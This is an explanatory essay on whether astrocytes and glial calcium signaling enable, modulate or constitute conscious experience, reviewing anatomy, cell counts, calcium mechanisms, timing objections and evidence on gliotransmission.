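# Astrocytes and Glial Signaling as Candidate Contributors to Consciousness

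## Astrocytes and the ways a cell could contribute to consciousness

Astrocytes are branched cells found throughout the brain and spinal cord. They are a type of glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system, and physiologists long regarded them as little more than glue for the neurons. Since the 1990s, researchers have shown that calcium levels inside astrocytes change in response to neuronal activity, and many think that astrocytes also release chemicals that act on neurons. Some researchers propose that this signaling helps to generate conscious experience, and a few hold that experience takes place in the astrocyte network itself. Whether any of them is right depends on physiology and on what "helps to generate" means, because a brain cell can matter to consciousness in different ways.

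### Neurons, glia and the shape of an astrocyte

Most theories of the brain focus on neurons. A neuron collects signals on its branches, the dendrites, and if the combined input is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, the action potential, down a long fiber called the axon. The axon ends at a synapse, a junction where the neuron influences the next cell by releasing a chemical, the neurotransmitter, across a narrow gap. Glutamate is the main neurotransmitter that excites the receiving neuron. The glia around neurons include oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in insulating myelin; microglia, the brain's immune cells; and astrocytes.

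The anatomist Michael von Lenhossek gave astrocytes their name, "star cells", in 1895. The star shape was probably due in part to the methods of the time, according to the review *On astrocyte-neuron interactions* (Khakh, 2025), which describes the cells as "bushy" instead. A mature astrocyte has a cell body, several major branches and thousands of much finer processes that extend into the spaces between neurons. Some of the thicker branches end in flattened "endfeet" on the walls of blood vessels. In the mouse cortex, 99.8 percent of astrocytes touch at least one vessel. Apart from the endfeet, an astrocyte has no obvious direction, unlike a neuron, which has a receiving end and a sending end.

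The finest astrocyte processes, some less than a tenth of a micrometer thick, lie beside synapses. Neuroscientists use the term "tripartite synapse" for the view that a synapse consists of two neurons plus the astrocyte process next to them. Not every synapse has an astrocyte process beside it. Heller and Rusakov (2015), in *Morphological plasticity of astroglia*, put the share that do at around 60 percent, whereas *Astrocyte heterogeneity and interactions with local neural circuits* gives 77 percent for the striatum (a structure deep in the brain), 86 percent for the hippocampus and 90 percent for the cortex. The estimates may differ because of the tissue studied and how close a process must be to count as a contact.

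Each astrocyte occupies its own territory. In rodents, neighboring territories overlap by no more than about 5 percent, but in the upper layers of the human cortex the overlap is noticeably larger. Where two astrocytes meet, they form gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell into the other. Astrocytes joined by these channels make up the astrocyte network, sometimes called the astroglial syncytium.

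Astrocytes lack the machinery for action potentials, and voltage changes in them fade quickly with distance. Khakh cites a length constant of only about 3.6 micrometers for voltage in an astrocyte, so a local change shrinks to roughly a third of its size over that distance. Such changes may regulate events at a nearby synapse but are unlikely to carry signals far through the network. Proposals about astrocytes and consciousness therefore focus mostly on calcium, whose concentration can rise in a tiny part of the cell or in all of it.

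### Housekeeping

Much of what astrocytes do is maintenance, without which neurons soon malfunction. The clearest example is the quick removal of glutamate after a neuron releases it. Glutamate that stays in the gap between cells keeps exciting the receiving cell, and too much can kill it. Astrocytes take up about 80 percent of the released glutamate, according to *Astrocytic modulation of neuronal signalling* (Purushotham and Buskila, 2023). An enzyme inside the astrocyte converts it into glutamine, a harmless precursor, which the astrocyte exports and neurons use to make new transmitter.

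Astrocytes also remove excess potassium from the fluid around neurons. Active neurons release potassium ions, and as the concentration outside rises, nearby neurons move closer to firing. If it stays high for long, they can no longer fire or pass on signals properly. Astrocytes take up the excess through channels and pumps, and pass some of it through gap junctions to areas with less potassium. Purushotham and Buskila describe experiments in which researchers disabled one astrocytic potassium channel, Kir4.1. Without the working channel, potassium built up outside the cells, the astrocytes also failed to clear glutamate, and the neurons became hyperexcitable.

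Astrocytes also supply neurons with fuel. They take up glucose from the blood and convert much of it to lactate, which they export for neurons to burn. They hold most of the brain's glycogen, its small reserve of stored sugar, and can turn this into lactate when demand rises. Khakh identifies metabolism as the core function of astrocytes, based on the genes that astrocytes in different brain regions have in common. He sees a broad division of labor in which astrocytes do the metabolic work and neurons specialize in processing information.

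Khakh also reviews evidence that astrocytes regulate neural circuits and behavior. If they only did housekeeping, they would have little more bearing on consciousness than the liver does. But housekeeping can also affect signaling, because an astrocyte that clears glutamate a little more slowly lets each signal at the synapse last a little longer. Researchers have long disputed whether astrocytes also release transmitters of their own, a process called gliotransmission.

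### How many there are

Writers on glia have often appealed to their numbers. For half a century, textbooks said the human brain had about 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, traced the history of this claim and found that the evidence from tissue sections had always supported a ratio of about one to one. A newer method, the isotropic fractionator, breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts them. It gives slightly fewer glia than neurons and puts the number of glia below 100 billion, while estimates from the older tissue studies range from 40 to 130 billion.

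The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the familiar figure of 86 billion suggests. That figure comes from four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five female brains and counted 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty is large, but far too small to support the claim that glia outnumber neurons ten to one.

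The ratio of glia to neurons also varies widely across the brain. Glia outnumber neurons in the cerebrum, but neurons far outnumber glia in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) counted two glia for every neuron in a cubic millimeter of human temporal cortex surgically removed from a patient with epilepsy (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*). *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* reports that mouse cortex has about 0.4 glia per neuron overall but 3.8 in its outermost layer.

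*Human astrocytes*, a review that discusses whether the ratio of glia to neurons tracks intelligence, reports that glia make up some 80 percent of the cells in the brains of African elephants and whales. This is the main difficulty for the idea. The human cortex does have more glia per neuron than the rat's, but that may simply be because large brains need more support cells.

Astrocytes are only some of the glia. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the cerebrum, contains an average of 4.8 billion astrocytes in women and 7.8 billion in men. Astrocytes make up 17 percent of the glia there in women and 20 percent in men, and oligodendrocytes make up about three quarters. Khakh's estimate that astrocytes form 20 to 40 percent of all brain cells is hard to reconcile with these counts, at least for the human neocortex, because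 the total also includes neurons, so astrocytes must be less than a fifth of it.

A more informative number is how many synapses one astrocyte can reach. Khakh gives about 56,000 excitatory synapses within the territory of an astrocyte in the mouse striatum, about 100,000 in the rat hippocampus and around 2 million for a human astrocyte. These counts include some synapses that the cell does not touch. The human figure is best read as an upper limit. The temporal cortex sample of Shapson-Coe and colleagues held about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. If a tenth of the cells were astrocytes, there were about 26,000 synapses for each astrocyte. For a typical astrocyte to have 2 million in its territory, every synapse would have to lie in about 75 territories at once. This comparison does not settle the matter, because the sample came from one patient and computers did much of the counting.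 Even with tens of thousands of synapses in its territory, one astrocyte could affect many neurons together.

Papo and Buldú (2025) point out in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* that network models of the brain generally omit glia. The omission is harmless if the goal is to predict neuronal activity and the predictions are accurate, but accurate predictions may not be enough to explain what experience consists in.

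### Enabling, modulating and constituting

Consciousness here means experience, such as the ache of a bad tooth, the look of a blue sky, or the fear in a nightmare. It does not require language or self-reflection, and a system could be intelligent without being conscious.

Being conscious at all differs from having a particular experience. Deep general anesthesia normally abolishes experience, whereas damage to the parts of the cortex that process color can leave a person awake and talking but seeing only in grays. Astrocytes might contribute to either, and evidence that they contribute to one is not evidence that they contribute to the other. They might help set the general level of arousal, which would bear on whether a person has any experience, or adjust how a patch of visual cortex responds, which would bear on what the person sees.

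Another distinction, which cuts across this one, is between three kinds of contribution. An *enabling condition* is something experience needs in order to occur but that is not part of it. Blood supply is the standard example. A person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds, but no one takes blood to be part of the experience itself.

A *modulator* changes experience by changing the activity on which experience depends. Caffeine, for example, blocks receptors through which the chemical adenosine dampens neurons. This changes how the neurons behave, and the drinker feels more awake. Caffeine helps explain the change in feeling only because it causes the change in the neurons.

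A *constituent* is part of the physical process that is, or directly realizes, the experience. Few examples are uncontroversial, because theories of consciousness disagree about which processes these are. On most neuroscientific accounts, though, when a person sees red, some of the activity of neurons in the visual system is a constituent of that experience, rather than only causing it or adjusting it from outside.

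One cell can contribute in more than one of these ways. Glutamate removal is an enabling condition, because neurons become damaged and die without it, and also a modulator, because its speed affects the signal. Researchers usually interfere with something and look for a change in consciousness, but this gives a positive result in all three cases. If disabling astrocytes makes an animal unconscious, that shows only that the astrocytes were needed, as blood is too.

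### Two readings of the constituent claim

Calling astrocytes constituents of experience is still ambiguous. On the *role reading*, they are constituents only because of their causal role. Papo and Buldú describe astrocytic signaling as integrating neuronal activity over space and time. Suppose that it does, and that such integration is part of what it takes for sights and sounds to belong to a single experience. Astrocytes would then be part of the experience because they integrate, and anything else that integrated in the same way, including an electronic device, would serve equally well.

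On the *property reading*, astrocytes are constituents of consciousness because of one of their own physical properties. One such view is that a feeling is a calcium wave, the physical movement of ions through tissue. On this view, a device that copied every effect of the wave on the neurons but contained no calcium would not reproduce the feeling.

The role reading roughly corresponds to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes distress and the wish to be rid of it. The property reading roughly corresponds to the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of physical state of the brain, just as lightning is an electrical discharge.

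Neither identity theory nor functionalism by itself gives a reason to include astrocytes. An identity theorist can identify pain with a state of neurons alone. A functionalist has to decide how finely to describe the causal role, and the status of astrocytes depends on that decision. If the role consists of relations among neurons, an astrocyte that alters a neuron's firing is an outside influence on the system, a modulator like caffeine. If astrocyte states are also among the states whose relations matter, the same astrocyte is a constituent of the system. A functionalist who counts astrocytes as constituents therefore needs a reason beyond their effect on neurons, since every modulator affects neurons.

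### Holding the neurons fixed

A thought experiment separates the views by comparing two versions of the same minute in the brain of a person who is awake and looking at a red apple. In the first version, her brain works normally. In the second, there is no astrocytic signaling. Calcium levels inside the astrocytes stay constant, no signals pass through their gap junctions, and they release nothing that acts on neurons. The housekeeping continues by some other means, and some intervention supplies exactly the effects that astrocytic signals would have had on neurons. The neurons still drive one another, and their activity matches the first version in every action potential, transmitter release and receptor current.

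If astrocytic signaling is an enabling condition, it contributes only by keeping the neurons working as they do in waking life. They are still working that way, so the experience should be the same. If the signaling is a modulator, it changes experience only through the neurons, which have not changed, so the apple should look just as red. If it is a constituent, part of what made up the experience is gone, so the experience may be altered, thinner or absent.

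The constituent view allows a change in experience but does not require one, because the missing part might have been redundant or too small to make a difference. The two readings can also differ on whether it matters how the intervention works. On the role reading, an intervention that responds to the neurons as astrocytes would have done has taken over their causal role, so the experience should survive. A recording played back on schedule would not respond to anything, so it would leave that role unfilled even though the neurons receive the same influences. On the property reading, this difference does not matter, since both interventions lack the calcium.

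We can't find out what the person experienced by asking her. She speaks by contracting muscles, which are controlled by motor neurons, which are driven by other neurons. All of these neurons do exactly what they did in the original minute, so if she said "what a red apple" then, she says it now, whether her experience is intact or has disappeared. The same applies if she answers by pressing a button or drawing the apple. Asking her the next day wouldn't help either, provided that her synapses have changed in the same way and so store the same memory.

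Some will take this as an argument against the constituent view, because the view seems to allow a person to lose her experience and go on sincerely describing it, with no corresponding change in her neurons. The strength of the objection depends on one's wider theory. A functionalist who thinks that the relevant roles belong to neurons will say that if all her judgments about her experience are unchanged, her experience cannot have changed. An identity theorist can reply that the judgment and the experience are different brain states, so one could in principle occur without the other. The same difficulty arises for any proposal that locates part of experience in something other than neuronal activity, such as the brain's electromagnetic field.

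No laboratory can alter astrocytes while holding all neuronal activity fixed. Astrocytes take up glutamate and potassium beside the same synapses where their signals might act, so interfering with them tends to disturb neurons immediately, as the Kir4.1 experiments show. Even an intervention that blocked only the calcium signals and left this uptake intact would change neuronal activity to whatever extent those signals normally influence it, and nobody can replace that influence synapse by synapse. No instrument can record every neuron in a human or mouse brain at the resolution of single spikes, either. If altering astrocytes changes how an animal wakes, sleeps or perceives, the experimenter will nearly always find altered neurons too, and the simpler explanation is then that the astrocytes modulated the neurons. The nearest practical substitute is to compare moments when the recorded neurons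 behave alike but the astrocytes differ, although any difference in the animal's behavior must then have come about through neurons that the recording missed.

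## Calcium signals in astrocytes: mechanism, speed and reach

At rest, an astrocyte has very little free calcium in its cytosol, the fluid that fills the cell. Calcium is far more concentrated in the fluid outside the cell and in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of tubes and sacs that stores it. When channels open in the cell's outer membrane or in the membrane of the endoplasmic reticulum, calcium flows into the cytosol. Researchers observe this by giving the cell a dye or protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium.

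### From transmitter to calcium

The best-understood route starts when a transmitter, such as glutamate or norepinephrine, binds to a receptor on the astrocyte's surface. The receptor activates phospholipase C, an enzyme on the inner side of the membrane, rather than letting calcium through. The enzyme splits a fatty molecule in the membrane, releasing a small messenger called inositol trisphosphate (IP3). IP3 diffuses through the cytosol and opens channels called IP3 receptors in the store's membrane. Calcium flows out of the store, raising its concentration in the cytosol. Pumps in the store's membrane then use energy to move the calcium back in.

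The most important of these channels in astrocytes is IP3 receptor type 2, or IP3R2. Researchers have bred mice without it to find out which calcium signals need the store. Lim, Ye and Paukert (2021) conclude in *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* that whole-cell calcium rises depend mainly on IP3R2. Small local signals become much rarer in these mice, but some remain, and touching or arousing the animal still makes them more frequent. Astrocytes therefore have at least one other source of calcium.

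### Release, leak and pumping

Polykretis, Ivanov and Michmizos (2018), in *A Neural-Astrocytic Network Architecture*, built a computer model of an astrocyte around a simple balance:

rate of change of calcium = release + leak − pumping

*Release* is the flow out of the store through the IP3 receptors. It depends on how much more calcium the store holds than the cytosol and on how many channels are open, which depends on both IP3 and calcium. A little calcium next to a channel helps it open, but a lot shuts it after a delay. The model represents this delay with a variable *h*, which falls as high calcium shuts the channels. The variable changes according to d*h*/d*t* = (*h*∞ − *h*)/*τ*, where *h*∞ is the value *h* would settle at under current conditions and *τ* sets how long this takes. *Leak* is a small flow that continues whether or not the channels are open. *Pumping* is the return flow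 into the store, and it speeds up as calcium in the cytosol rises.

At rest, release and leak together equal pumping. Suppose that calcium now rises slightly above its resting level, by an amount *c*. The extra calcium opens more channels, which adds roughly *r* × *c* to the release. It also makes the pumps work faster, which adds roughly *p* × *c* to the pumping. The disturbance therefore changes at the rate

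d*c*/d*t* ≈ (*r* − *p*) × *c*

A rise in calcium dies away if *r* is smaller than *p* and amplifies itself if *r* is larger. The value of *p* depends mostly on the pumps, but *r* grows with the amount of IP3, because channels that have bound IP3 respond more strongly to calcium. The threshold is the level of IP3 at which *r* overtakes *p*. Above it, a small disturbance that would die away at lower IP3 grows into a large rise, which ends only when high calcium has shut the channels and the pumps can bring calcium back down.

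Polykretis and colleagues simulated the effects of such thresholds by activating synapses next to one fine branch of their model astrocyte for 30 seconds. A single active synapse raised IP3 a little but caused no large calcium rise, because the IP3 spread into the inactive surroundings. Three of the seven synapses were enough to cause a large rise, after about 20 seconds. Even with all seven active, the rise faded before it reached the cell body. It got there only when the modelers also activated neighboring groups of synapses. The separate rises then met and opened ryanodine receptors, another set of store channels, which respond to calcium itself.

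Because the numbers come from a simulation, their exact values matter less than the pattern. Polykretis and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have detected astrocytic responses to a single active synapse. One explanation they offer is that their model includes only mechanisms inside the cell, whereas a real astrocyte can also let calcium in from outside.

### Local signals and whole-cell rises

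The smallest calcium signals occur in the fine processes and in the endfeet. *Extracellular Calcium Influx Pathways in Astrocyte Calcium Microdomain Physiology* notes that they vary in size and duration and also occur when no nearby synapse is active. In the cerebellum, some continue after a toxin has blocked all action potentials, so a local signal is not always a response to a neuron.

The thinnest processes have no room for the internal store, so their calcium must come from elsewhere. Some seems to come from mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which blocking a pore in the mitochondrial membrane made local signals far less frequent.

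In a whole-cell rise, calcium increases in both the cell body and the processes. In awake mice, these rises tend to start in the outer processes and reach the cell body several seconds later. When arousal is low, some fade before reaching the cell body, much as they do in the model. A whole-cell rise can therefore combine events from different parts of one astrocyte, but only slowly and within a territory much smaller than a millimeter.

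### Waves from cell to cell

A *calcium wave*, in the strict sense, is a rise in calcium that spreads from one astrocyte to the next. Researchers often also use the term for a rise that travels within one cell or for simultaneous rises in many cells, which has caused some confusion about how common waves are.

Cornell-Bell and colleagues discovered astrocyte calcium waves in cell culture (*Glutamate Induces Calcium Waves in Cultured Astrocytes*, 1990). They grew astrocytes from the hippocampus until the cells touched, loaded them with a calcium-sensitive dye, and added glutamate. Calcium inside the cells rose promptly and then oscillated, and the rise often spread as a wave through one cell and into its neighbors. The team proposed that astrocyte networks might be a long-range signaling system in the brain. The idea was striking at the time because astrocytes had seemed unable to signal over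 a distance.

Calcium waves pass between astrocytes in two ways. IP3 and calcium can move directly through gap junctions, or an astrocyte can release ATP. ATP, which carries energy inside cells, acts as a signal outside them by binding to receptors on the next astrocyte, which then makes its own IP3. Fujii, Maekawa and Morita (2017), in *Astrocyte calcium waves propagate proximally by gap junction*, separated the two routes by poking a single cultured astrocyte and blocking one route at a time. Close to the poked cell, a lasting rise in calcium spread quickly through gap junctions. Farther out, a briefer rise spread slowly as ATP diffused through the fluid.

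Results from cultured cells may not hold in the brain, however, and reviewers disagree about whether calcium waves occur in healthy adult tissue. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* notes that researchers had seen waves in the retina and in the white matter of newborn animals, but not in the gray matter of the cortex, either in slices or in living animals. *Sparse short-distance connections enhance calcium wave propagation in a 3D model*, by contrast, states that work in slices and living animals has confirmed waves under normal conditions. A more recent review, *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*, describes waves as prominent during development and in disease but limited in the healthy mature brain.

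Some calcium waves recorded in the cerebellum of awake mice may have been caused by surgery. *Motor Behavior Activates Bergmann Glial Networks* reports three kinds of calcium event in Bergmann glia, the specialized astrocytes found there. "Sparkles" stayed within single fibers of a cell. "Bursts" spread outward as true waves across the fibers of some 10 to 40 cells. "Flares" appeared when the mouse moved and covered areas at least hundreds of micrometers wide. Later experimenters who let the animals recover properly from the surgery needed for imaging saw bursts very rarely or not at all. Lim and colleagues suggest that ATP released by injured tissue triggered the earlier bursts.

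On this evidence, calcium waves are probably uncommon in the healthy adult cortex. This is a problem for any theory in which consciousness depends on them throughout waking life.

### Norepinephrine and widespread rises

The calcium flares turned out to have a different cause, norepinephrine, which comes mainly from the locus coeruleus. This is a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem whose axons branch through most of the brain. When an animal is startled or starts to run, these neurons release norepinephrine in many places at almost the same time.

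Ding and colleagues (2013), in *α1-Adrenergic receptors mediate coordinated Ca2+ signaling of cortical astrocytes*, recorded calcium in the cortex of awake mice. When they stimulated the mice's whiskers or startled them with a puff of air, astrocytes responded with widespread, coordinated calcium rises, unlike the small local signals typical of brain slices and anesthetized animals. Prazosin, a drug that blocks one class of norepinephrine receptor, the α1 receptors, strongly suppressed both evoked and spontaneous rises. In other mice, a toxin that damages the axons of the locus coeruleus removed more than 90 percent of the norepinephrine in the cortex and prevented nearly all detectable astrocytic calcium signals.

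Paukert, Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Norepinephrine controls astroglial responsiveness to local circuit activity*, filmed astrocytes in the cortex and cerebellum of running mice, using a calcium-sensitive protein made by the astrocytes. Running activated astrocytes in both regions at the same time, and depleting the brain of norepinephrine abolished the effect. A calcium wave would have taken a minute or more to travel from the visual cortex to the cerebellum, so it cannot explain the timing. Light alone rarely activated astrocytes in the visual cortex, although it did activate the neurons there. When the light coincided with a release of norepinephrine, the astrocytes responded much more. Norepinephrine thus seems to activate astrocytes and also make them more sensitive to the activity of nearby neurons.

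Other groups have found the same dependence in the cortex. *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state* identifies arousal and norepinephrine as major drivers of spontaneous calcium changes in the mouse visual cortex. *Multicore fiber optic imaging reveals that astrocyte calcium activity in the mouse* reports that prazosin weakened astrocytes' responses when mice started moving or reared up.

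It is a little less certain that norepinephrine acts on astrocytes directly rather than through neurons. *Ethanol abolishes vigilance-dependent astroglia network activation in mice by inhibiting norepinephrine release* reports that mice lacking the α1A receptor in all cells lost almost all of the widespread calcium rises in the cerebellum. That result cannot show which cells need the receptor. When researchers deleted the gene only from astrocytes and their relatives, the response fell by only about 40 percent, even though more than 94 percent of the gene's messenger RNA in the cerebellum was gone. Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining response to receptors that the cells made before the deletion and still had a month later. This is plausible, and since nearly all of the messenger RNA disappeared, few other cells in the cerebellum can be making the receptor.

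The rises are widespread but not uniform. Gray, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Noradrenergic terminal short-term potentiation enables modality-selective integration of sensory input*, recorded from the visual cortex and cerebellum of the same mice while the animals ran on command. A bright natural scene increased the response in both regions, but the increase was 3.7 times as large in the visual cortex. A dimmer scene increased the response in the visual cortex by 33 percent and did not change it in the cerebellum. So these rises can reflect something about what an animal sees, as well as how aroused it is. The difference between the regions seems to come from neurons, because activity in the visual cortex made nearby axon endings release more norepinephrine, and the astrocytes responded to it.

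### The timing objection

Conscious perception is fast. A face appears on a screen and within a fraction of a second the viewer sees it, together with the sound of a voice and the feeling of the chair. Calcium waves are slow, and this gives rise to an objection to the idea that they bind such things together:

1. If calcium waves unite events in distant parts of the cortex into a single experience, they must travel between those parts by the time the experience occurs.
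2. A stimulus becomes conscious within a few hundred milliseconds.
3. The parts of the human cortex involved can lie centimeters apart.
4. Calcium waves travel at only tens of micrometers per second.
5. Therefore, calcium waves do not unite those events into a single experience.

*Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* gives a speed of 15 to 23 micrometers per second for calcium waves, depending on the preparation and the stimulus. At that speed, a wave would take about 7 to 11 minutes to travel one centimeter. An action potential moving at one meter per second, a modest speed for an axon, travels the same distance in 10 milliseconds. If a stimulus becomes conscious in 300 milliseconds, a calcium wave would cover only 5 to 7 micrometers in that time, which is less than the width of an astrocyte's cell body.

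Better measurements are unlikely to show that calcium waves are fast enough to link brain regions in the time a stimulus takes to become conscious. Estimates of that time vary with the experiment and the theory, but not by a factor of a thousand. Alfredo Pereira, who proposes that astrocytic calcium waves carry feeling, puts conscious episodes at about two seconds, and a wave travels 30 to 46 micrometers in that time. Considering regions that are closer together doesn't help much, because a wave takes between 43 and 67 seconds to travel even one millimeter.

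A more promising proposal is that astrocytes in many places start to respond at the same time, as they do when norepinephrine reaches them, so no wave has to travel across the cortex. But these simultaneous calcium rises are also too slow. In the experiments of Gray and colleagues, calcium in the norepinephrine-releasing axon endings of the visual cortex peaked 5.2 seconds after the mouse began to run, and in those of the cerebellum after 3.2 seconds. The rise begins before the peak, but a mouse presumably does not need several seconds to see what is in front of it.

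A defender could also say that waves contribute to something slower, such as a mood that lasts for minutes. The objection does not rule this out, because it applies only to perceptions that come and go within a second and to the unity of those perceptions. It also does not apply to electrical signaling between astrocytes, which matters for James Robertson's proposal that experience occurs in the astrocyte network.

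### Fast local signals

Some writers conclude from the evidence on timing that astrocytes are too slow to take part in perception at all. *Astroglial Isopotentiality and Calcium-Associated Biomagnetic Field Effects on Cortical Neuronal Coupling* notes that astrocytes respond only once neuronal activity reaches a certain level, and argues that this suggests astrocytes, unlike neurons, do not work at the millisecond scale of perception.

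*Astrocytes modulate sensory-evoked neuronal network activity* reports that stimulating a mouse's hind paw changed neuronal activity rapidly, whereas astrocytic calcium rose only after a delay. In the visual cortex of young ferrets, astrocytes lagged behind neurons by several seconds, according to the review *Glia Regulate the Development, Function, and Plasticity of the Visual System*. These astrocytes preferred lines of a particular orientation and were even more selective than the neurons around them, so their calcium carried detailed information about the stimulus despite the delay.

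In *Cortical Circuit Activity Evokes Rapid Astrocyte Calcium Signals on a Similar Timescale* (2018), Stobart, Ferrari and colleagues reported much faster signals. They filmed astrocytes and neurons in the mouse cortex simultaneously, using a different calcium-sensitive protein for each, while deflecting the awake animals' whiskers. Calcium rose in some astrocyte processes and endfeet only about 120 milliseconds after the neurons responded. These fast signals hardly depended on IP3R2. They also persisted when the team blocked norepinephrine, acetylcholine and serotonin, so the likely cause is activity at nearby synapses. The calcium may enter through NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor, in the astrocyte's own membrane. In awake mice, reducing the number of these receptors on astrocytes weakens the fast signals.

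An earlier paper, *Rapid stimulus-evoked astrocyte Ca2+ elevations and hemodynamic responses in mouse somatosensory cortex* (2013), also reports brief calcium rises with a rapid onset in a large proportion of cortical astrocytes, detectable only with an analysis that made weak signals stand out. Together the two studies are good evidence that some astrocytic calcium signals begin within the time it takes a stimulus to become conscious, so it is wrong to say that astrocytes are simply too slow.

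But a calcium signal that starts in time may still take effect too late. On the role reading, though not on the property reading, we must also count the time the calcium takes to change something else, such as the activity of a synapse.

### Do the fast signals reach far enough?

To integrate distant regions, a signal in one region has to affect another. The fast signals that Stobart and colleagues found occur in fine processes and endfeet, and there is no evidence that they travel to other regions. There is also little reason to expect them to, because a calcium rise spreads far only when something keeps renewing it, usually IP3-triggered release from the internal store, and the fast signals largely don't depend on IP3R2.

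In *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes* (2024), Cahill, Collard and colleagues tested how far the effects of a small, brief input spread. In slices of mouse cortex, they used a laser to release a little glutamate or GABA (the brain's main inhibitory transmitter) onto one part of one astrocyte. The transmitter covered about 25 square micrometers for a second or less. Among the directly stimulated astrocytes, 21 of 24 responded to glutamate and 19 of 27 to GABA. Activity also increased in most groups of neighboring astrocytes, within a field of view 300 micrometers across.

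So a very local event can affect other astrocytes, but slowly. In the stimulated cell, calcium events were most frequent a minute or more after the input, and the increase often lasted until the recording ended at two and a half minutes. Gap junctions were partly responsible for the neighbors' response. With less of the main gap-junction protein, or with the junctions blocked by a drug, the neighbors still began to respond at about the same time but stayed active for less time. The field of view was too small to show how far the effect could spread, but 300 micrometers is only 0.3 millimeters.

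A release of norepinephrine can raise calcium in astrocytes across distant regions. But when astrocytes in the visual cortex and the cerebellum respond together, they do so because both have received norepinephrine from the same brainstem neurons, those of the locus coeruleus, whose axons reach both regions. Simultaneous calcium rises therefore don't show that the astrocytes have passed signals to one another or combined information from the two regions.

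### Are they frequent enough?

An astrocytic signal needed for perception would also have to occur almost every time an animal perceives something. An average delay of 120 milliseconds does not show that it does, because a signal could have that average delay and still often fail to appear.

Studies seem to conflict on whether astrocytes respond directly to sensory stimulation. Ding and colleagues concluded that astrocytes in awake adult mice do not respond directly to the glutamate that stimulation releases, because almost every signal disappeared without norepinephrine. Paukert and colleagues found that light alone seldom activated astrocytes, and others have found only very weak visual responses in stationary mice. But the fast signals in the whisker experiment persisted when norepinephrine was blocked.

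Part of the explanation is probably technical. The finest processes contain so little fluid that ordinary indicators barely show their calcium, and a large rise in the whole cell can hide a small one. Lim and colleagues explain that indicators attached to the cell membrane reveal many signals that earlier methods missed. The older finding that large rises are rare without arousal may therefore be correct, while the conclusion that astrocytes are otherwise silent may be wrong. If large rises are that rare, they are poor candidates for a constituent of ordinary perception, since a person can see well while sitting quietly. Small local signals may be frequent enough, but no one has shown that they accompany every perceived stimulus.

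These local signals could still matter within a region by changing how its synapses behave. Neurons would then carry the result to other regions and do any fast integration across the cortex. Someone who holds the property reading could say instead that an experience consists of many small calcium rises in different places. They would then have to explain what unites these rises into one experience, given that calcium in one place cannot affect calcium in another quickly enough except through neurons.

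## How astrocytes act on neurons, and how far this is established

A calcium rise in an astrocyte can affect nearby neurons in two ways. The astrocyte may release a chemical that binds to receptors on the neurons, or change the amount of transmitter, potassium or fuel in the fluid around them. Researchers agree that astrocytes control this fluid, but they have argued for well over a decade about whether astrocytes in a healthy brain also release transmitters when neurons activate them.

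### Routes that need no transmitter release

The review *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* lists the control of potassium and transmitter levels among the well-established functions of astrocytes. It is less clear how much astrocytes adjust these functions in response to signals. An astrocyte that always cleared glutamate at the same rate would keep its neurons healthy but would not influence their activity from moment to moment.

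Experiments on fruit flies show that an astrocyte can make such an adjustment with the inhibitory transmitter GABA. *Astrocyte Ca2+ Influx Negatively Regulates Neuronal Activity* reports that a sudden rise of calcium in fly astrocytes quickly lowered the amount of GABA transporter in their outer membrane. The transporter takes GABA back up, so with less of it GABA should linger and inhibit neurons for longer. Neuronal activity fell and the flies soon became paralyzed. The experimenters forced the calcium up, so the result shows that this route can have a strong effect but doesn't show how much flies ordinarily use it.

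*Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* cites work indicating that astrocytic receptors in mammals may regulate both potassium and the uptake of transmitters. Signals also affect fuel supply. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes how norepinephrine binds to β2 receptors on astrocytes in the hippocampus, causing them to release lactate, which supports neurons while a memory forms. Housekeeping and signaling are therefore hard to separate, since the same norepinephrine that raises calcium in an astrocyte can also change how well the cell supplies neurons with fuel.

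### Glutamate, D-serine and ATP

Neurons release transmitter from vesicles, membrane sacs that fuse with the cell's surface and empty outside it. Astrocytes may do the same, or they may release transmitter through channels in the membrane. *What do we know about gliotransmitter release from astrocytes?* finds more support for vesicles as the main mechanism, and treats the release of GABA and glutamate through channels as a newer finding that other laboratories still needed to confirm.

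Glutamate from an astrocyte can reach receptors outside the synapse, including some on the axon ending of the sending neuron. In one experiment, researchers electrically stimulated an astrocyte in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while recording from a nearby neuron. Small excitatory currents in the neuron became more frequent for a time, as one would expect if the axon endings were releasing more transmitter. The effect disappeared when the researchers filled the astrocyte with a toxin that prevents vesicles from fusing.

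NMDA receptors respond fully to glutamate only if the amino acid D-serine, or a similar molecule, is also bound to them. An astrocyte that releases D-serine therefore helps a neuron's NMDA receptors respond to glutamate from other neurons, but does not excite the neuron by itself. These receptors are often necessary for long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after intense activity. Many neuroscientists regard LTP as part of how the brain stores memories. In 2010, Henneberger and colleagues filled astrocytes in hippocampal slices with a substance that held their calcium steady, and nearby synapses could no longer undergo LTP. Adding D-serine to the fluid around the slices fully restored it. This is good evidence that the synapses had lacked D-serine and had not simply been damaged.

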